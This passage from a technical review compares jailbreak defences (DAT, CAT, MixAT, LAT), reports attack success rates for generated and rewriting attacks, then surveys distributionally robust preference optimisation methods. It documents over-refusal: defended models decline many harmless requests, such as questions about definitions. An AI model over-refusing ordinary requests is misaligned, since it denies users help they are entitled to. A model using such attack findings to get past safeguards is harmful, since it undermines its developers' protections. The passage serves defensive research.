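Rewriting attacks succeed least often against MixAT, which trains on rewritten requests and suffixes, but it remains vulnerable to generated prompts. Each method does well against the kind of text it trains on, so a developer who claims "broad coverage" for a model needs to specify which sources of prompts it covers.

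Results on Qwen2.5-14B were in the same direction. Generated prompts succeeded on 92% of requests after CAT, 75% after MixAT and 14% after DAT. At least one attack succeeded on 93%, 75% and 18% of requests, respectively. No Qwen model was trained on generated prompts alone, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two ingredients.

### More prompts and better prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour on Llama-3-8B. When they raised it from one to 16, the success rate of attacks using generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%, and the share of harmless requests answered stayed near 40%.

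The 22% is lower than the 32% in the main comparison, although both models used 16 prompts per behaviour. The main DAT model also answered more harmless requests, 46.4%, so the two runs probably used different settings that led to a different balance between robustness and refusal. A ten-point gap from settings alone is a reason to treat single figures as approximate, but the fall from 54% to 22% is much larger than that gap.

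Covering more prompts seems to help mainly where the original model would have failed. Training on the 16 generated prompts least likely to draw a harmful answer from an undefended model gave a success rate of 61%, worse than training on one well-chosen prompt. The models trained on the best and worst 16 prompts were matched for compliance. The finding supports the severe selection in DAT, though the theorem doesn't account for that selection.

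### The cost in harmless answers

According to the original figures, DAT lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen. On Llama, CAT alone lowered the share by the same amount, so adding the generated prompts made the model much more robust without lowering it further. On Qwen, the share was eight percentage points lower with DAT than with CAT. Qwen's accuracy on a set of easy science questions also fell, from 86.2% to 81.6%.

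When Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues varied the training settings on Llama, DAT kept a better trade-off between robustness and compliance than CAT and MixAT at every setting. Even when its compliance was close to the original model's, DAT was about as robust to generated prompts as the earlier methods. Generated prompts often defeat those methods, so matching them is a modest standard.

A later evaluation found a larger loss of helpfulness. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested the released DAT models with their own code. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 80.0% in the undefended model to 42.4% in the DAT version on Llama, and from 84.0% to 50.0% on Qwen. DAT-Qwen refused 76% of the questions about definitions and 56% of those about historical events, while the undefended model refused none of either. Each category has only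 25 prompts, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

The released models also vary little in how they refuse, despite training on a wide range of prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 harmful requests, and a single sentence made up 99.7% of the answers from each DAT model. On Qwen, training made that model's usual refusal more likely and every other kind of refusal they tested less likely.

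Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that training on fixed reference answers leaves a model's behaviour after other openings undetermined, including when an answer has started badly. The proof assumes that the model's predictions at different points in an answer can vary independently. Real networks share parameters across those points, so the proof does not predict what they do. In a test where the first eight tokens of an answer were already compliant, DAT-Llama went on to comply 9% of the time and refused explicitly 16% of the time. Most of the other answers were broken text, such as one token repeated over and over. The model was therefore seldom harmful, but more often because its text broke down than because it refused.

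### Testing with the generator used for training

The most serious objection to DAT's results is that the training prompts and the hardest test prompts come from the same diffusion model, LLaDA. The two sets cover different harmful behaviours, so the trained model cannot simply have memorised the test, but it could have learned to recognise LLaDA's style.

Rewriting attacks offer a partial check, since they use an ordinary language model to produce natural-sounding requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' retest gave quite different success rates from the original tests, in which these attacks succeeded on only 8% of requests against DAT-Llama and none against DAT-Qwen. Those low rates had seemed to answer the objection. The table gives both sets of rates; LAT is the released latent adversarial training model.

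| Model | Generated prompts: original / retest | Rewriting: original / retest | Any attack: original / retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 98 / 99% | 30 / 70% | 100 / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 94 / 92% | 15 / 56% | 94 / 96% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 32 / 15% | 8 / 38% | 36 / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, undefended | 99 / 98% | 45 / 92% | 100 / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 14 / 11% | 0 / 35% | 18 / 44% |

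The retest confirms the protection against generated prompts, but it also used prompts from LLaDA, so it does not resolve the objection. Its rewriting attack was much stronger than the original one against every model, including the undefended ones. Against it, DAT cut attack success on Llama by a little under half, compared with about 85% for generated prompts. Much of the measured gain therefore seems to depend on the source of the prompts.

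The comparison puts DAT at some disadvantage, because a rewriting attack can adapt to the model's refusals, while the generated prompts are fixed in advance. DAT also did 18 points better than LAT against rewriting, so some of its protection carries over to other natural-language text. It is unclear whether this protection comes from the generated prompts or the perturbations, since the retest did not include CAT or the model trained on generated prompts alone.

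Akhondzadeh and colleagues are promoting a competing method, but their other results for DAT are mostly close to the original ones or more favourable, and the stronger rewriting attack affected all the defences they tested. The rate at which any attack succeeded was still far lower for DAT than for LAT.

### Coverage from other sources

A separate experiment tests the coverage idea without a diffusion model. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse requests rewritten by an attacker model, which had learned by reinforcement learning without jailbreak templates. On five kinds of attack absent from training, the model's harmfulness score fell by 43.2% on average. This score reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its harmful answer is. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that an otherwise identical model trained on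 one fixed family of attacks did not generalise in this way.

This is fairly direct evidence that prompt variety matters, and here the test prompts did not come from the training generator. The gains were uneven, though. Against an adaptive rewriting attack, the harmfulness score fell by only 20% to 28%. For translated requests, it rose slightly on one of the two benchmarks, from 0.040 to 0.115. The main comparison of DAT includes neither translated nor past-tense requests.

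The model in *CHASE* refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but its score on a general conversation benchmark fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, and it refused more harmless requests that involved fiction or role-play. Attackers often use these framings, so a model trained on varied attacks can easily learn to treat the framing itself as a sign of an attack.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained on several sources of attacks at once, including rewritten requests, suffixes and LLaDA's prompts, and refreshed the attacks after each round. They also replaced the fixed refusal with the model's own response to the undisguised request. The rate at which any attack succeeded fell to 14% on Qwen and 8% on Llama, and rewriting alone succeeded 3% and 0% of the time. The Qwen model answered only 31.2% of the harmless requests, fewer than the DAT-trained model, and the Llama model answered 44.0%,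 about as many as its DAT-trained counterpart.

The new training target makes it hard to say how much of this improvement came from coverage. A control run on Llama used the same kinds of attack but trained the model to reproduce fixed refusals, with ordinary conversations mixed in to preserve helpfulness. After three rounds, at least one attack succeeded on only 2% of the test requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of the harmless ones.

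## Preference fine-tuning under Wasserstein and divergence sets

Robust versions of preference training have mostly outperformed the ordinary version when preferences in deployment differ from those in the training data. The experiments do not show that one uncertainty set works better than another, and none measured harmful answers.

Researchers have trained the same language models on the same preference data with Wasserstein, KL and chi-square uncertainty sets, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

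### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which answer in each pair people preferred. A reward model learns to predict these choices. The language model then learns to write answers with a high predicted reward while staying close to the reference model it started from.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, its loss is

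$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}$$

where π_θ gives the probabilities of the model in training, π₀ those of the reference model, and β is a constant. This is the logistic loss with a margin of βh. Every pair starts with h = 0 and a loss of about 0.69, and the loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer.

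### The Wasserstein and KL objectives

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) minimises the worst-case DPO loss over a ball around the training data. The WDPO version uses a Wasserstein ball, and the KLDPO version uses a KL ball. In both, a data point consists of the prompt, the two answers and the label.

Neither worst case is practical to compute for a large model, so the algorithms minimise something simpler:

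$$\text{WDPO:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\rho_0\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|_2^2}\qquad\qquad \text{KLDPO:}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i,\quad q_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$$

The experiments use the gradient penalty of a small 2-Wasserstein ball and the exponential weights of a KL ball, so they assume the equivalence between sets and penalties without testing it. If WDPO does well, that is evidence that a gradient penalty helps, but it doesn't show whether the model is robust over any Wasserstein ball.

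The WDPO code departs further from the theory. Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the token embeddings, as CAT does. They also drop the square root because its value was too noisy in the small batches that each processor handles. The code therefore penalises the mean squared gradient, as Sinha and colleagues' method does through its fixed penalty on movement. Xu and colleagues justify dropping the square root on the grounds that this gives an upper bound, but that is true only when the mean squared gradient exceeds 1.

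The DPO loss also makes the penalty easy to avoid. The gradient of one pair's loss has size

$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta h}}\,\|\nabla_z h\|_2$$

With β = 0.01, the value used in the Llama experiments, this starts at 0.005 times the gradient of h. It shrinks as h grows, so a model can lower the penalty just by becoming more confident, as image classifiers can.

KLDPO fixes the temperature τ, and all preference pairs start with equal weight. Once two pairs differ in loss by 0.05, the harder one has 1.6 times the weight of the other at τ = 0.1, but about 22,000 times at τ = 0.005. Xu and colleagues used temperatures across this whole range, so their training ranged from mild reweighting to using little more than the hardest pairs in each batch.

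Their theory covers a simpler class of policies, in which the log probability of an answer is linear in known features up to normalisation. The error in the robust parameters falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* points out a gap in this proof: it applies a bound for fixed parameters to parameters chosen from the data. That paper proves the n^(−1/2) rate for its own method with Wasserstein and KL sets. Both rates concern sampling error, not performance after a shift.

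### Results under imposed shifts

Xu and colleagues tested a precise shift in preferences in a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model. A classifier scored texts for anger and fear, and the training preferences came from a mixture with a weight of 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear. The researchers then tested the models on mixtures ranging from all fear to all anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and worsened steadily as the weight on anger grew. The performance of both robust versions changed little across the mixtures, and both beat DPO under shift.

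A larger experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 objectives. The training preferences were based on two objectives at a time, and the test used five scores, at least three of which were not used in training. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five. All the scores come from the same reward model and probably overlap, so better training in general could explain this result as easily as robustness to a new preference.

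The third test measured skills. Xu and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt, trained on the best and worst according to ArmoRM, and ran a public set of benchmarks:

| Model | Following instructions: DPO / WDPO / KLDPO | Hard mathematics | Multistep reasoning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48 / 52 / 56% | 8 / 9 / 8% | 35 / 34 / 32% | 17 / 19 / 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 / 62 / 74% | 8 / 6 / 19% | 36 / 36 / 35% | 30 / 30 / 32% |
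| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 / – / 75% | 3 / – / 22% | 44 / – / 36% | 33 / – / 37% |

KLDPO gained the most, mainly in following instructions and, on the two larger models, in mathematics. On two other benchmarks, no robust version differed from DPO by more than two points. WDPO has no result for the largest model because its second gradient computation made training too resource-intensive.

These benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so they do not test a change in preferences. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training. Under DPO the 8B model solved fewer mathematics problems than the 1B model, which suggests that DPO had damaged it and that KLDPO mainly avoided the damage. Xu and colleagues give no error bars and did not match the strength of the two methods. Although τ and ρ₀ are both 0.005 on the 3B model, they measure different things.

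### Three sets on the same preferences

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* adds a chi-square set and a second base algorithm, REBEL. In each round, REBEL generates new pairs of answers and fits the model's change in relative log probability to the difference in their rewards. All the models trained on preferences from ArmoRM. The test used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted the share of pairs on which training had moved the model towards the answer people chose:

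| Model and base algorithm | Ordinary | Wasserstein | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, DPO | 72.1% | 73.5% | 74.1% | – |
| Llama-1B, REBEL | 73.8% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-8B, DPO | 72.9% | 74.2% | 75.4% | – |
| Llama-8B, REBEL | 75.0% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Every uncertainty set raised the score, by 1.3 to 3.5 points, and the sets differed from each other by at most 1.2 points within a row. The reported margins of error are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the ranking of the sets could be due to chance. Changing the base algorithm from DPO to REBEL, with no robustness in either, raised the score by about 2 points, as much as some of the sets did.

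Chi-square was also the most stable choice in a repeat of the anger and fear experiment. However, the algorithms differ in more than their uncertainty sets. The KL version fixes its temperature, while the chi-square version solves for the worst case in every batch. In the jailbreak experiments with WARDEN, solving for the temperature made a large difference even when the kind of set stayed the same.

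### Uncertainty about the labels alone

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object to uncertainty sets that cover whole examples, meaning the prompt and answers as well as the human judgement. Developers largely control which prompts and answers they collect, but human judgements stay noisy however many are collected. Letting the adversary also shift weight towards unlikely prompts may therefore make training needlessly cautious.

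Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves the prompts and answers alone. Let q be the share of people who prefer the first answer in a pair. The adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies (p − q)² ≤ r q(1 − q), which is a chi-square ball around a single label. Unless p reaches 0 or 1, the loss on the pair becomes exactly

$$\text{DPO loss}\;+\;\sqrt{r\,q(1-q)}\;\beta|h|$$

The loss differs by β|h| depending on which answer wins, so the added term is √r times the standard deviation of the loss over the label. This is the usual variance penalty applied within each pair, and it discourages the model from strongly preferring one answer when people disagree. If the data contain only one vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and the method is ordinary DPO.

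With r = 0.1 and 70% of people preferring the first answer, the adversary lowers q to 0.555, and the optimal model fits that value. If the share preferring the first answer is between about 35% and 65%, the adversary can reach an even split, and the optimal model keeps the reference model's relative preference.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and reversed the labels with a fixed probability. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model's answer beat the preferred answer in the dataset, for DPO and for DPO-PRO at two radii:

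| Probability of reversal | Scored by a reward model: DPO / r = 0.008 / r = 0.1 | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 / 32.6 / 27.2% | 43.8 / 43.2 / 40.3% |
| 0.3 | 28.2 / 27.8 / 27.0% | 36.2 / 35.2 / 33.5% |
| 0.6 | 21.8 / 22.0 / 24.1% | 27.0 / 28.8 / 28.0% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level when a reward model scores the outputs, but in their own results DPO scores higher at noise level 0.3. DPO also wins two of the three comparisons judged by a language model.

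DPO-PRO's clear advantage comes at a reversal rate of 0.6, where most labels are wrong. Reversing labels at that rate puts every q between 0.4 and 0.6, on the wrong side of 0.5. At r = 0.1, the model should learn no preference from pairs in this range, so DPO-PRO does better by ignoring misleading data. A model without any preference training might have done as well. At a reversal rate of 0.3, the labels still point the right way, and ignoring pairs in this range discards useful information.

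In a second test, a language model wrote reward functions for a public health programme. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. When labels were reversed with probability 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. Label noise should not nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so these results probably vary a great deal between runs.

### Reweighting parts of an answer

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) puts a divergence ball around pieces of the model's own answers. It builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a form of RLHF that rewards individual tokens using a model trained with DPO.

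The set reweights spans of tokens rather than single tokens, despite the title. The algorithm splits each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.05. A span's loss is the average over its tokens, which share the span's weight equally. Each answer starts with the same total weight, divided equally among its spans. The KL version then gives spans exponential weights and solves for the temperature in every batch. The chi-square version minimises the mean loss plus √r times the standard deviation.

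At the start of an update, the loss on a token is minus its advantage, where the advantage is how much better the token turned out than the model's average choice. The adversary therefore gives extra weight to high-loss spans, which are the ones that turned out badly, and training discourages them more strongly than it reinforces good ones.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other sources, formats and subjects:

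| Test | RTO | KL version | Chi-square version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 73.2% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Same, with a prompt to reason step by step | 74.4% | 77.4% | 79.5% |
| Same, in Spanish | 66.0% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| Competition problems | 18.0% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% |

All three methods scored about 80% when trained on the school arithmetic problems themselves, so the gains appeared only when the training and test data differed. But the gains were largest on the test closest to the training data and small after translation. The uncertainty set contains only reweightings of answers to the training prompts, so it would not include Spanish prompts at any radius.

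The comparison has other weaknesses. Jin and colleagues used a single random seed, and they gave RTO a smaller batch of generated answers and a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model than they gave the robust versions. When they reweighted whole answers instead of spans, the chi-square version still scored 77.7% on school arithmetic, but only 18.6% on the competition problems. Reweighting spans seems to matter mainly for harder problems.

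The KL and chi-square results also do not show which divergence is better, because the two versions apply penalties of different sizes. In the small-ball approximation, the KL radius of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.14 standard deviations, and the chi-square radius of 0.1 gives 0.32. A KL radius of 0.05 would have matched the chi-square penalty.

In coding tests with Qwen3-8B, the robust versions beat RTO by 8 to 10 points on basic Python and by 2 to 3 points on competitive programming. A model with only supervised fine-tuning scored about as well as the robust versions on both, so robust training may only have avoided losses that RTO caused. On a third test, the KL version scored 2.4 points below RTO.

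### Which set covers which change

Preferences can change because different people use the model, labels can be wrong, and users can send prompts unlike those in the data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* and Xu and colleagues describe their methods as protection against preference shift, but the practical algorithms cover these changes very unevenly:

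| Uncertainty set | Different people | Wrong labels | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-square over pairs | if their choices are already in the data | no, it gives hard-to-fit wrong labels more weight | no |
| Wasserstein, with a penalty on embeddings | no, the labels stay fixed | no | only tiny changes to the embeddings |
| Chi-square on each label | moderate changes of opinion | yes, if the data record disagreement | no |
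| Mixtures of known groups | yes, if the groups have labels | no | no |

Suppose 10% of the pairs reflect a preference for short answers, and half of the eventual users share it. A KL ball of radius 0.51 contains the user population. If every labeller preferred long answers, no radius is large enough, because reweighting cannot reverse a label.

A full Wasserstein ball could include reversed labels at a finite transport cost, as in the linear classifier. WDPO's gradient penalty does not account for label reversals, so covering the shift cannot explain why WDPO succeeded in the anger and fear experiment, where only the preferences changed. The penalty may have helped by limiting how closely the model fitted the training preferences. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that even the full ball relies on a transport cost that may not match what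 people consider similar.

Other methods each target one kind of change directly. Xu and colleagues describe Group Robust Preference Optimization as applying the idea of group DRO to DPO losses from each group's own dataset. It requires a record of who gave each preference, whereas WDPO and KLDPO do not. R3M, a method for training reward models, treats wrong labels as rare outliers and aims to recover the reward behind the correct ones. This is also how classical robust statistics handles outliers, and it is the opposite of what a KL adversary does. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods without an adversary that use transport to move a model's preferences or rewards towards a chosen target.

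### Measures of safety

None of the four experimental papers measured harmful answers, attack success or over-refusal. Xu and colleagues measured emotions, general answer quality and benchmark skills, Kim and colleagues measured win rates, and Jin and colleagues measured performance on mathematics and code. Jin and colleagues also state that their method has no formal guarantee against adversarial or worst-case safety failures.

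The test on HH-RLHF comes closest, because some of its pairs concern harmlessness. But it only compares the probabilities of two existing answers, without having the model write one. If training raised the probability of a refusal from 1% to 2% and left a harmful answer at 50%, the pair would count as a win.
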